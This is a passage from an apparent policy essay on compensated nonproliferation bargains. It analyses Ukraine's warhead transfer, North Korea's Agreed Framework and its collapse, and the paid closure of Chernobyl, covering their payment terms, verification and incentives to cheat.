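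Soon after independence, officers of the rocket army in Ukraine told the foreign and defence ministries what an independent nuclear force would require. The warheads lasted 10 to 15 years at most, and many would expire before 2000. Ukraine had no test site and would have needed its own supply of tritium, a gas that boosts a nuclear explosion and decays over time. The force would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. The government accepted that it should give the weapons up, but it did not mention the review in public, perhaps because revealing that Ukraine had less to lose by disarming than the other side had reason to think would have weakened its bargaining position.

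Ukraine still asked for security guarantees in exchange, along with a say in how the weapons were to be destroyed and someone else to pay for destroying the missiles, silos and bombers. It also claimed compensation for the value of the highly enriched uranium in the warheads, which can be diluted into low-enriched uranium for power reactors.

By May 1992 Ukraine had already given away part of its bargaining power by letting Russia remove the tactical warheads without settling any payment for their uranium. President Leonid Kravchuk had stopped the shipments in March, complaining that he had no proof Russia was dismantling the weapons. He resumed them about a month later, after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians watch the dismantling.

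In September 1993, Kravchuk and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia agreed to exchange the strategic warheads for reactor fuel. The deal collapsed almost immediately, amid complaints in Kyiv that Kravchuk had conceded too much and a dispute over whether it covered all the weapons. The United States, which had left the talks mainly to the other two governments, then began mediating. In November, Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, ratified START I, the American-Soviet treaty on reducing strategic weapons, with conditions. It claimed ownership of the weapons, suggested that Ukraine had to eliminate only 42 percent of the warheads, and demanded compensation for the tactical warheads as well.

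### The terms of January 1994

On 14 January 1994, Yeltsin, Kravchuk and President Bill Clinton signed the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) and its annex in Moscow. They also exchanged private letters. The table shows the whole package, including the amount of debt relief, which Russia and Ukraine agreed on in February.

| Compensation | Payer | In return for | Where promised |
|---|---|---|---|
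| Reactor fuel, starting with 100 tons of low-enriched uranium within ten months | Russia | Strategic warheads, starting with at least 200 within ten months | Statement and annex |
| Cancellation of $400–520 million of gas debt | Russia | Tactical warheads removed by 1992 | Private letter |
| At least $175 million in dismantling aid | United States | Destroying missiles, silos and bombers | Statement |
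| Security assurances | Russia, United States, Britain | Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons | Statement |

Russia owed Ukraine the fuel that the uranium in the warheads would yield, minus the cost of diluting the uranium and making the fuel rods. Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament* put Ukraine's potential gain from the uranium at $1 billion. Ukraine was in effect selling the uranium, whereas the dismantling aid only covered Ukraine's costs.

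Russia's atomic energy ministry did not have the money to start, even with the compensation divided into tranches. The United States therefore advanced the ministry $60 million and would later deduct this sum from its payments for Russian uranium under a separate contract.

The debt relief cost Russia little. Ukraine owed it $1.5 to $2 billion for natural gas, but the American envoy Strobe Talbott pointed out that Russia had little prospect of collecting the money. For the same reason, the relief was probably worth less to Ukraine than its face value, although it reduced a debt that Russia could use as leverage.

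The private letters contained promises that Kravchuk and Yeltsin preferred not to make public. Kravchuk promised to finish the transfer by 1 June 1996, but did not want the Rada to know how much faster this was than the seven years START I allowed. Yeltsin promised to pay for the tactical warheads, but feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same if they found out. In The White House's *Trilateral Meeting with President Boris Yeltsin of Russia on Security Issues* (1994), the American record of the meeting, Yeltsin describes the letters as "part of the package".

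Ten days later Kravchuk asked the Rada to withdraw its reservations. In *Letter of President L. Kravchuk to Speaker of the Verkhovna Rada*, Kravchuk (1994) presented the security guarantees, the $175 million and the fuel as meeting the Rada's own demands, but did not mention the deadline or the debt relief. On 3 February the Rada ratified START I by 260 votes to 3 without the troublesome conditions, although it did not agree to join the NPT until November. The Rada changed its position on START I within three months, which is some of the best evidence that the package made a difference.

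### Warheads for fuel, month by month

The annex made the first exchange small, so each side could see whether the other was delivering before it gave up most of what it had. Ukraine had to send about a tenth of its strategic warheads in ten months, or 20 a month. To meet the private deadline, it would then have to send the other 1,700 in eighteen and a half months, or about 90 a month.

In February Russian and Ukrainian officials agreed on monthly schedules for shipping the warheads and the fuel. Ukraine sent the first 60 warheads in March and complained that Russia was slow to ship the fuel, which had begun to arrive by April. Each shipment of warheads was irreversible but small, so if Russia had defaulted at that point, Ukraine would have lost about 3 percent of its strategic warheads and could have kept the rest. Leonid Kuchma, who as prime minister had said that Ukraine should declare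 itself temporarily a nuclear state, defeated Kravchuk in the presidential election of July 1994 and continued the shipments.

Verification was easy because Russia could count the warheads it received and Ukraine could count the fuel rods. Ukrainian experts also monitored the dismantling in Russia to make sure the warheads would not be used again. The Russian military regarded allowing this as a nearly unprecedented concession. The United States had to rely on reports from the other two governments because the Russians did not want to discuss the details of dismantling in front of Americans.

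In May 1996 a dispute over the debt relief threatened to stop the final transfers, and the theory would lead one to expect such trouble over the last instalment. Ukraine had surrendered the tactical warheads four years earlier and could not take them back, so its leverage over the debt relief came from the strategic warheads it still had. The two governments settled the dispute, and the last two trains left on 31 May.

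A White House fact sheet issued the next day, which appears with the US Department of State's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994), described the fuel rods as "being delivered according to a schedule". This suggests that Russia still owed some fuel when Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold.

### Equipment and services instead of cash

The American dismantling aid came from the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, often called Nunn-Lugar after the two senators who launched it in 1991. At first the United States refused to give Ukraine any of this aid until the Rada approved Ukraine's disarmament commitments. In June 1993 it changed the condition and offered to begin the aid as soon as Ukraine started removing warheads from its missiles.

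The Defense Department ran the programme and mostly gave equipment and services, such as cranes, cutting tools and transport for particular jobs. Like the construction work on Israel's airbases, this aid was hard to divert to other uses. The department hired contractors and spent much of the money on American firms, which made the programme easier to defend in Congress. Its agreements with recipient governments gave American officials the right to examine how those governments used the equipment and to inspect the records.

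By the end of April 1996 the United States had earmarked almost $400 million for Ukraine, more than twice the promised minimum. Dismantling continued for years after the last warheads had left. Ukraine destroyed its last missile silo in October 2001, and a decade later it still had not disposed of the solid fuel from its SS-24 missiles. It also sold some older missiles and bombers to Russia, usually in exchange for further debt relief.

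The right to inspect equipment does not ensure that the recipient will use it. GAO reported that the Defense Department had spent almost $100 million on a plant in Russia's Krasnoyarsk region to dispose of liquid fuel from dismantled missiles. In 2002 the department learned that Russia had already used the fuel to launch commercial satellites. Russian officials had said they would supply the fuel, but the Americans had no binding commitment and no right to inspect the tanks. They had effectively paid in advance, and had checked their own construction project more carefully than Russia's supply of fuel. The loss was financial, since the fuel was no longer available for missiles.

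### Paying for uranium on delivery

In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy low-enriched uranium that Russia would make from 500 tons of highly enriched uranium taken from its dismantled warheads. Russia made the last delivery in December 2013. Over those two decades it shipped about 14,400 tons of low-enriched uranium and earned roughly $17 billion, and the fuel generated around a tenth of American electricity.

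This bargain was easier to enforce than most because the buyer, an American company, paid for a measurable product that it could resell. Neither side needed to trust the other for more than a few shipments at a time, since Russia could have stopped shipping and kept the uranium if the company had stopped paying, and would have lost the income if it had stopped shipping.

Russia and the United States still quarrelled over money. The price of the fuel covered the enrichment work and the natural uranium used to make the fuel. American law limited how much of the natural uranium Russia could sell in the United States, and Russia struggled to find other buyers as prices fell. Deliveries stalled in 1998. They resumed the next year after three Western companies agreed to buy much of the natural uranium and the American government bought a backlog for $325 million. The fixed price for the enrichment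 work then exceeded the market price, and in 2002 the two sides replaced it with a formula linked to the market. Both disputes were about how to divide the gains, and both sides lost income while shipments were stalled.

Americans visited the Russian plants and installed instruments that measured the uranium as workers diluted it. Russians could check that the American buyer used the uranium for peaceful purposes. The United States bought the uranium to get warheads dismantled, but its monitors could not watch Russia dismantle them, so they had to infer that the uranium came from weapons.

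### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine joined the NPT in Budapest on 5 December 1994. The same day, Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum promising to respect its independence and existing borders and to refrain from force and economic coercion against it. They also promised not to attack it with nuclear weapons, except in response to an attack it made with a nuclear-armed ally, and to seek immediate action by the United Nations Security Council if anyone used or threatened to use such weapons against it. The signatories would consult if a question arose about any of these commitments.

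None of the main promises was new. James Baker, the American secretary of state when the talks began, had agreed to assurances only if they repeated existing commitments. The Americans also insisted on the word "assurance", which in diplomacy is weaker than "guarantee" (Baldwin uses the word differently). Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both, so the American delegation stated for the negotiating record that the word meant "assurance". Kravchuk nevertheless told the Rada about "guarantees". In July 1993 Ukraine had proposed a treaty on security guarantees, but American officials did not want to have to take one to the Senate and refused.

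In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea and backed an armed revolt in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine. This violated the assurances, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington. Ukraine called for the consultations it was entitled to. American and British ministers met its foreign minister in Paris, but Russia's foreign minister refused to join. Russian officials later argued that they had promised only not to use nuclear weapons. This is wrong, because the memorandum also covers borders and the use of force in general. In February 2022 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine would ask for consultations again and that, if they failed, it could doubt the whole 1994 bargain. Russia invaded five days later.

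By then Ukraine had nothing left to withhold under the bargain. It could have answered a Russian attack by stopping the warhead trains while they were still running, but the last had left in 1996, and Russia's promise had no end date. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and later sent weapons, though the memorandum required neither. They had not broken it, since they had promised only to respect Ukraine's borders, not to defend them. A treaty that obliged other states to act after an attack might have protected Ukraine better, but no state was offering one.

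### Whether Ukraine could have kept a usable arsenal

Some critics think Ukraine should have kept the weapons. The Wall Street Journal's *How Bill Clinton Sealed Ukraine's Fate* (2022) argues from declassified records that Clinton's officials pushed Ukraine to give up its deterrent and offered no real replacement. The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* cites a memo in which James Woolsey, who became Clinton's CIA director, judged that Ukraine's defence industry could support a nuclear-armed state.

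Pifer considers the arsenal a "wasting asset" that would have cost more than Ukraine could afford and left it isolated. The National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024) likewise argues that Ukraine traded deteriorating and dangerous warheads for things it needed. Woolsey's point has some merit for the missiles, because Ukrainian factories had built the SS-24s, but missiles are useless as a nuclear deterrent without working warheads. Many of the inherited warheads would have expired well before 2014. To deter Russia that year, Ukraine would have needed to build an industry to replace them during an economic collapse and against the opposition of Russia and the United States. That seems very unlikely, though Ukraine might have kept a few weapons in uncertain condition for some years. It would also have needed to gain independent control of the weapons without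 provoking the attack it feared.

If the arsenal was worth so little to Ukraine, the payment may have had low additionality. The Rada had declared in 1990, before independence, that Ukraine would not have nuclear weapons. Belarus and Kazakhstan, which also inherited nuclear weapons, agreed to give them up with much less bargaining. But in July 1993 Kravchuk had said that Ukraine would keep its 46 SS-24s, and one deputy in the Rada wanted to spread disarmament over fourteen years. The package probably made disarmament faster and more complete. The last warheads left five and a half years before the START I deadline. This is difficult to credit to the fuel and money alone, because American officials had also made clear that a nuclear-armed Ukraine could not expect normal relations with the West.

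## Fuel oil and reactors for North Korea's plutonium freeze, 1994-2002

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would stop producing plutonium, which can fuel a nuclear weapon, in return for yearly fuel oil and eventually two nuclear power reactors. It kept its plutonium plants shut under constant inspection for eight years, but during that time it also began secret work on enriched uranium, the other material that can fuel a weapon. The agreement broke down after the United States confronted North Korea about the uranium work in 2002.

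### What each side promised

A reactor that burns natural uranium leaves plutonium in its spent fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it. In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under the NPT, that it had separated about 90 grams. The inspectors' samples suggested it had separated more. North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites that might have shown how much, and in spring 1994 it unloaded reactor fuel containing enough plutonium for about five weapons.

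The *Agreed Framework* (1994, text in "The World and Japan" Database) gave North Korea one month to freeze its reactors and related plants and let the IAEA monitor them. Only one reactor was running, a 5-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon. A 50-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon and a 200-megawatt reactor at Taechon were under construction. The freeze also covered the reprocessing plant, and North Korea agreed to store the unloaded fuel without reprocessing it.

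The United States agreed to arrange two light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts by a target date of 2003. American officials considered this type harder to use for weapons, according to GAO's *IAEA's Activities in North Korea*. Until the first reactor was ready, the United States would arrange 500,000 tons a year of heavy fuel oil, a thick residue that power stations burn, to replace the energy lost through the freeze. The frozen programme was producing only 5 megawatts, so most of the energy being replaced was what its unfinished reactors might have produced later.

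Within three months, both sides were to reduce barriers to trade and investment. They would also open liaison offices in each other's capitals and eventually exchange ambassadors. The United States would formally assure North Korea that it would not threaten or attack it with nuclear weapons. North Korea would stay in the NPT and take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that renounced reprocessing and uranium enrichment. The Framework does not contain the word "enrichment", and only the clause on the 1992 declaration ruled it out. That clause included no inspections of its own.

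The order of the steps mattered because it let each side keep something valuable in reserve, the United States the reactor components and North Korea the spent fuel. North Korea had to freeze its plants first, and the oil would start within three months. Once the two sides had a contract for the new reactors, the IAEA could resume ordinary inspections at sites outside the freeze. When a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, but before the key nuclear components arrived, North Korea had to satisfy the IAEA about its past plutonium. It would finish dismantling the old plants when the new reactors were complete. The Congressional Research Service (2001) pointed out that this order postponed the disputed inspection, the dismantling and the removal of the spent fuel by at least five years.

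The American promise rested on a letter to Kim Jong Il, *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (Clinton, 1994), in which the president pledged to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil. If other arrangements failed for reasons beyond North Korea's control, he would try to supply them from the United States, subject to the approval of Congress. Like Brown's letter to Egypt in 1979, this committed the president to ask for money that only Congress could grant.

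### Who paid

The United States, Japan and South Korea founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in March 1995 to build the reactors and buy the oil. The European Union joined its board in 1997. KEDO estimated that the reactors would cost $4.6 billion. South Korea agreed to pay 70 percent of that, and Japan agreed to lend the equivalent of $1 billion. The United States paid for most of the oil and part of KEDO's administrative costs. By the end of 2001, according to KEDO's *Annual Report* (2002), South Korea had contributed $605 million, the United States $311 million, Japan $293 million and the European Union $82 million.

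North Korea was to repay KEDO for the reactors over twenty years without interest, starting three years after completion. At an interest rate of 5 percent, those terms would have subsidized a little over two fifths of the price, even if North Korea had repaid in full.

KEDO had more trouble with the oil, because the Framework fixed the quantity but legislatures decided how much money to provide. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) found that the cost of a ton, including freight, rose from under $86 in February 1999 to $123 in August. KEDO covered its shortfalls with suppliers' credit and bank loans secured by a $19 million Japanese deposit. In 2001 it owed $107 million for oil, had $73 million in contributions to pay for it, and carried the unpaid balance into the next year.

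### Promise and performance

The table sets the main promises beside what happened. North Korea's are in the first four rows.

| Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the plutonium plants | November 1994 | Kept until December 2002 |
| Carry out the 1992 declaration with South Korea | Continuing | North Korea worked on enrichment in secret |
| Satisfy the IAEA about past plutonium | Before key reactor components arrived | Never came due |
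| Dismantle the old plants | On completion of the new reactors | Never came due |
| Sign a reactor supply contract | April 1995 | December 1995 |
| Deliver 150,000 tons of oil | October 1995 | On time |
| Deliver 500,000 tons of oil a year | Every October | Late in at least four of the six years to 2001, by up to four months |
| Complete the reactors | 2003 (target) | First concrete in August 2002, project cancelled in 2006 |
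| Reduce trade barriers | January 1995 | A few exceptions in January 1995, wider easing in June 2000 |
| Open liaison offices | No date | Neither side opened one |

KEDO was late with the oil but delivered nearly all of it. It was due to have delivered 3.15 million tons by October 2001, and had delivered 3.10 million by that December. North Korea could not always use the oil as fast as it came. In 2001 its power stations burned about 453,000 of the 560,000 tons that KEDO delivered, and its storage tanks were nearly full at the end of the year.

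In 1998 KEDO was $47 million in debt and behind schedule, and North Korea began maintenance work at its idle reprocessing plant. The senator who opened the U.S. *Senate Hearing 105-652* attributed the maintenance work to the late oil deliveries. If he was right, North Korea was responding to a small default with a similarly small threat that it could reverse.

The reactors fell much further behind. KEDO broke ground at Kumho, on the east coast, in August 1997, but did not sign the main construction contract until December 1999. Its members had argued over how to share the cost, and in August 1998 North Korea fired a long-range missile over Japan, which then suspended its contribution for several weeks. North Korea also caused some of the later delay. In April 2000 it withdrew about half of its 185 workers from the site in a dispute over their contracts, and KEDO's contractor brought in about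 430 workers from Uzbekistan. North Korea also needed new power lines to use the electricity, and nobody had promised to provide them.

The missile test did not violate the Framework, but it weakened political support for the deal in the United States. In *Recent Developments in North Korea*, the record of a congressional hearing after the launch, one member said that he had supported the deal, "somewhat begrudging at times", even after North Korea diverted oil to its army, but that the missile had made him doubt it. Congress first cut the $35 million budget for oil and then restored it with conditions. According to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*, these included progress in talks between the two Koreas and on ballistic missiles. North Korea had agreed in the Framework to hold talks with the South, but it had promised nothing about missiles, so the payment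 now depended partly on something outside the deal. Similarly, the Framework had promised a reduction in trade restrictions within three months, but the United States lifted most of them only in 2000, after North Korea had suspended its missile tests.

### What inspectors saw and what they missed

The IAEA verified the freeze well because its inspectors stayed at Yongbyon, seals and cameras covered the plants, and a running reactor would have been easy to notice. A weapon needs roughly 4 to 8 kilograms of plutonium. The small reactor could make about 6 kilograms a year, so the freeze prevented up to 50 kilograms over eight years. In November 2002 the CIA estimated that the two unfinished reactors could have produced another 275 kilograms a year once complete. That estimate assumes North Korea could have finished them, which is doubtful given the famine and economic collapse of the 1990s.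 It never finished them after the freeze ended either, so stopping construction may have been the payment's most lasting effect.

Checking how North Korea used the oil was harder than checking the reactors. KEDO put flow meters in seven power plants to check that the country used it only for heat and electricity. GAO reported that power cuts disabled the equipment, including an outage of about three months at the plant that burned the most oil. Nobody monitored the oil in storage tanks or in transit. State Department officials thought that North Korea might have misused about 5 percent of the oil. But heavy fuel oil is hard to turn into petrol or diesel, which limited the military value of any oil North Korea diverted.

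The inspectors had little access outside Yongbyon. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear plant at Kumchang-ri, which the Framework gave the United States no right to visit. North Korea asked for $300 million to allow a visit. It let Americans visit in May 1999, and they found empty tunnels. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2009) reports that American food aid rose from 200,000 tons in 1998 to almost 700,000 in 1999. Washington denied that it was paying for the visit, and the famine was reason enough to send food, but North Korea could well have concluded that it could get aid in return for letting Americans check their suspicions.

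North Korea did work on uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. A centrifuge hall is far harder to find than a reactor because it can fit inside an ordinary building and gives off little heat. North Korea obtained sample centrifuges from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, probably in the late 1990s. In November 2002 the CIA said North Korea was building a plant that could supply uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. In 2007 American officials said they were less sure how far the work had gone, which suggests that in 2002 it may have consisted more of buying equipment than of building a plant.

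### Why payment for the visible plant left the hidden one alone

The model from the first section shows how a recipient can keep one half of a bargain scrupulously and cheat on the other. Suppose freezing the visible plant costs the recipient 100 a year, inspectors are certain to notice a restart, and the payer gives 120 a year in arrears. With δ at 0.9 and no other penalty, a profit of 20 a year makes an honest future worth V = 200. A recipient caught cheating loses this year's payment and that future:

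120 + 0.9 × 200 = 300.

Restarting the plant would save only 100, so the freeze holds.

Now add a hidden programme that is worth e a year to the recipient after its own costs. The payer discovers it in any year with probability q, and discovery ends the whole arrangement. The recipient will leave the programme alone only if

q(b + F + δV) ≥ e.

This is the same compliance condition, with the hidden programme's chance of detection replacing the visible plant's. If e is 50 and q is one in ten, the recipient gains 50 by cheating and expects to lose 30. It will enrich uranium in secret and maintain the freeze to keep receiving the payments. The payer could prevent this by raising the payment to 140 a year or the chance of detection to one in six. If the chance of detection were one in fifty, the payment would have to be 340, and if it were zero, no payment would be enough.

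Paying for restraint in one activity can even create the hidden programme, by pushing the recipient into a substitute that nobody monitors. While North Korea's plutonium plants were running, a second route to a bomb may not have been worth pursuing, which would make e negative. Once the plants were shut, enrichment became the only way to add to the stock of bomb material, so its value rose. The direct remedy is to inspect the substitute as well, as Iran's 2015 agreement did by covering centrifuge workshops and uranium mines.

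North Korea may instead have feared that the reactors would never come and started enriching uranium as insurance. In the model, doubt about the future lowers δ. At δ = 0.5, the honest future is worth only 40, a detected cheat loses 140 instead of 300, and the expected loss from the hidden programme falls from 30 to 14. Or North Korea may have intended to cheat from the start. The timing fits all three explanations, since the first centrifuges probably arrived after the freeze had begun, when the reactors were already late.

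### The collapse

In October 2002 American officials visited Pyongyang and accused North Korea of enriching uranium. They believed that North Korea admitted this, though it later denied doing so. On 14 November KEDO's board decided to stop oil deliveries from December. By KEDO's account, North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003 and restarted Yongbyon. It then reprocessed the fuel it had stored since 1994, which held about 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

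The obvious penalty for enrichment was to stop the oil, which was also the payment for the plutonium freeze. By withholding the oil over enrichment, which nobody could inspect, the United States lost control over plutonium production, which the IAEA had inspected successfully for eight years. If the United States had kept paying, North Korea would have seen that enrichment carried no penalty. The agreement gave the board no smaller penalty, such as cutting the oil in proportion to the breach. The freeze was also easy to reverse because North Korea still had the plants and the fuel, whereas Ukraine had shipped its warheads away.

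South Korea and Japan had wanted to keep building the reactors. The Mail & Guardian's *US, partners to end N Korean reactor project* (2005) reports that Washington took almost two years to wear down its partners' resistance to ending the project. KEDO suspended construction in December 2003 and cancelled the project in May 2006, after spending $1.56 billion. South Korea, whose government had been the most reluctant to stop, had paid $1.13 billion of that. North Korea lost the chance of two modern power stations but kept construction equipment worth about $44.5 million.

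### Whether it was a good bargain

Leon Sigal, an American political scientist who has written extensively on the negotiations, argues that the Framework achieved its purpose because North Korea separated no plutonium for eight years. In his view, North Korea cooperated when the United States kept its promises and retaliated when it did not. Robert Gallucci, who signed the agreement for the United States, has also defended it as better than war or an unchecked plutonium programme. Charles Kartman, who ran KEDO from 2001 to 2005, criticised the cancellation in Fox News' *U.S., Japan Formally Kill Off North Korea Nuke Deal*, saying that troubling regimes were "being isolated and threatened" instead of coaxed into a better position. The negotiators were defending their own work, but the inspection record supports them on plutonium. Sigal's claim about retaliation fits the maintenance work of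 1998 better than the enrichment, because North Korea concealed the enrichment and a hidden threat could not have sped up deliveries.

Critics replied that the United States was paying a country that had already broken its word. At a hearing five years after the signing, recorded in *U.S. Policy Toward North Korea II*, a member of Congress complained that North Korea had become the largest recipient of American aid in East Asia, receiving by his count over $645 million since 1995, including food. Koch, Scheber and Guthe's 2018 study for the National Institute for Public Policy, *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, compared North Korea with Germany after 1919, Iraq after 1991 and a Soviet radar that violated a missile treaty. It concluded that violators usually cared more about cheating than enforcers did about stopping them, and that the United States had moved from threats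 to inducements once it had signed the Framework. It also concluded that the threat of military action may be the most effective inducement where compliance is hard to obtain.

As they acknowledge, their evidence can't show how often payment fails, because they chose four cases in which somebody cheated. Threatening war was also dangerous in Korea, where North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. The complaint that the deal rewarded a violator is only partly right. The NPT allows a member to run reactors and even to reprocess fuel under inspection, so the freeze went further than anything North Korea already owed. But North Korea had already promised to account fully for its plutonium, and the Framework let it wait years to do so and linked its compliance to a new reward. That set a bad precedent, though the freeze was perhaps worth it.

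*Designing Treaties with Adversaries*, an essay on the blog designingdecisions, also criticises the sequence of steps. It argues that each side had to act before it could be sure that the other would, which made it rational for both to hedge. The essay proposes placing $5 billion in escrow and releasing $100 million a month as long as sensors show that enrichment stays below 3 percent. Escrow would have protected North Korea's payments from Congress, but the sensors would have missed the hidden programme, because they measure enrichment only where they are installed. The essay is more persuasive about delay, because North Korea gave up its plutonium production at once, while the most valuable part of its compensation was at least nine years and two American presidential elections away. The hardest exchange, full inspection for the reactors' nuclear components, was still to come when the bargain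 collapsed.

Shortly before the Framework collapsed, Martin's *Rewarding North Korea* (2002) used it to test the theory of positive sanctions, a tradition that began with Baldwin's article. The Framework seems to refute that literature's proposition that governments are unlikely to offer rewards to their adversaries. But Martin thought special circumstances explained much of the choice, since the United States had no good alternative and its allies would bear most of the cost. He found that the later history confirmed the theory's warnings. The nuclear bargain was workable when isolated from other disputes, but linking it to missiles and relations with the South made it easier to defend in Washington. These pressures shifted both sides' expectations from a limited improvement in relations to an "all or nothing" transformation. In Baldwin's terms, the baseline had moved, so partial performance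 looked like failure. This is a single case, and Martin considered it too early for a final judgement, but the conditions Congress added in 1998 fit his account closely.

### Fuel for disablement, 2007-2009

The United States tried again with more partners and smaller steps. In the Six-Party Talks, which also included China, Japan, Russia and South Korea, North Korea agreed in February 2007 to shut Yongbyon in return for 50,000 tons of fuel oil. It would get another 950,000 tons, or aid of equal value, for disabling the plants and declaring all its nuclear programmes. Disabling meant removing or cutting equipment so that a restart would take months.

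This time the countries supplying the oil could match deliveries to steps that inspectors could see. Manyin and Nikitin report that China and South Korea appeared to adjust their shipments to the pace of the disabling work, and that Russia and the United States delivered everything they had promised. The United States spent $146 million on oil and $20 million on the disabling. North Korea, in turn, unloaded reactor fuel more slowly when it considered the oil late. By early 2009 it had received about three quarters of the million tons and carried out most of the disabling steps.

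The exchange still did not cover enrichment. In June 2008 North Korea declared how much plutonium it had but gave no account of enrichment, and that December the talks stalled over whether inspectors could take samples. In April 2009 North Korea launched a rocket. After the Security Council condemned the launch, North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its plants. It tested a second weapon in May. Congress then refused the new administration's request for more than $150 million to fund further oil and dismantling.

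In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant at Yongbyon, which their hosts said had 2,000 centrifuges. The plant was in a building where inspectors had monitored the disabled fuel workshop until April 2009. North Korea could hardly have mastered the technology and built the plant in the next nineteen months, so it had almost certainly developed the centrifuges elsewhere while it was receiving the oil.

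## Closing Soviet-designed reactors in Ukraine, Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria

Between 1996 and 2009 Ukraine, Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria shut down ten working nuclear reactors that Western governments considered too dangerous to run. All four received compensation, which makes these closures the closest historical parallel to paying a developer to shut down an AI system. Ukraine closed Chernobyl under a political agreement with the G7 and the European Commission, and the other three closed their reactors as a condition of joining the European Union. Every reactor stopped on time, but dismantling them has taken much longer than planned, and the compensation covered only part of the cost of replacing the lost electricity.

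### How Chernobyl's closure acquired a price

Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union kept the other three running. Ukraine's parliament tried to close them before anyone offered to pay. WISE, an anti-nuclear group in Amsterdam, reports in *Chernobyl will finally be closed permanently* (2000) that parliament asked Moscow in February 1990 to shut the plant before 1995. After a fire in the second reactor in 1991, it voted to close the other two within two years. The G7 began a nuclear safety programme for the region in 1992 but left Chernobyl out because Ukraine already planned to close the plant by the end of 1993, a British minister told the UK Parliament (Hansard, 1998).

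In late 1993, because of the economic crisis, Ukraine's parliament reversed its decision to close Chernobyl. The next year the European Union offered Ukraine an action plan that included closing the plant, with 100 million ecu of aid (the ecu was the forerunner of the euro). The offer of closure money came only after Ukraine had decided to keep the plant open. Such timing creates a perverse incentive to abandon planned closures. However, the crisis gave Ukraine a real reason to want the electricity, and there is no sign that parliament acted in order to get more money.

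In April 1995 President Leonid Kuchma announced that Ukraine would close the Chernobyl plant by 2000, and his government asked for $4 billion. By October it had relaxed the demand (Reeves 1995, *Ukraine drops its price to shut Chernobyl*). Ukrainian negotiators also complained of unequal treatment. The West was not pressing Russia to shut the reactors of the same type that it was running at Kursk, about sixty kilometres from the Ukrainian border.

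The Jamestown Foundation's *G-7 Pressure Ends in Deal to Close Chernobyl* (1995) quotes Yuri Kostenko, Ukraine's environment and nuclear safety minister, as saying the West had made it clear that credits for the energy sector and other needs "would be halted" if Ukraine did not sign. By Baldwin's test, withdrawing credits that Ukraine already expected would be a punishment, so the offer came with a threat. But Kostenko had a motive to exaggerate the pressure, since he had to defend a deal worth much less than his government had demanded.

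### The memorandum of December 1995

The G-7 and Ukraine signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between The Governments of The G-7 Countries* in Ottawa on 20 December 1995, while Ukraine was still sending its nuclear warheads to Russia. The attached financial table lists $2,307 million in grants and loans. The donors had already committed the $498 million in grants: $349 million for nuclear safety and decommissioning, $102 million for energy investment, $43 million for restructuring the power sector and $4 million to plan for the social effects. The other $1,809 million was in loans for energy investment, some of which were pending until the lenders had seen feasibility studies.

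Almost four fifths of the package was debt, and the grants came to an eighth of what Ukraine had asked for. The parties had agreed that projects that earned revenue, such as power stations, would get loans and that others could get grants. This is a sensible rule for a bank, but it meant that Ukraine would have to borrow most of the money to replace the electricity it was giving up.

The grants were also small compared with the cost of closure. Chornobyl NPP, the organisation that runs the site, quotes estimates of 541 million ecu over fifteen years for decommissioning and 505 million dollars over six years for social protection. Slavutych, the town where the workers lived, depended on the plant.

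The commitments on both sides were loose. Jamestown Foundation's *Chernobyl*, reporting Kostenko's announcement of the agreed text in November, calls it not legally binding. Ukraine had wanted to match the closure schedule to the aid schedule, and had sought guarantees from the individual governments because the G7 is not a legal entity. The signed text has no such schedule and no penalty for either side. The parties agreed only that their representatives would meet at least once a year to monitor progress and discuss obstacles.

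### Closure without most of the loans

Ukraine shut Unit 1 on 30 November 1996, less than a year after signing. Unit 2 had not run since the fire, so only Unit 3 was still operating. The government formally closed Unit 2 in March 1999. By May 1998 the European Union had allocated 60 million of its 100 million ecu to work at the site. Donors were also funding a 118 million ecu project for safety improvements at Unit 3 and facilities for nuclear waste. Some of the grant money was therefore reaching projects while Unit 3 was still running.

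Ukraine wanted the loans mainly to finish two reactors, Khmelnitsky 2 and Rovno 4, which were at an advanced stage of construction when the Soviet Union collapsed. The memorandum named them as a priority, provided they were the cheapest way to meet Ukraine's needs. The European Investment Bank doubted that Ukraine needed the reactors. It concluded that the country was short of electricity because power stations had not paid for fuel, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. The project's coordinator at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which lends in eastern Europe, replied that the new reactors were still the cheapest option because the existing power stations were old.

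Ukraine had said it would close Chernobyl only if it received funding for the two reactors. But on 5 June 2000, before the loans had been decided, Kuchma announced during a visit by President Clinton that the plant would close on 15 December. Clinton pledged $78 million towards a new shelter over the wrecked fourth reactor.

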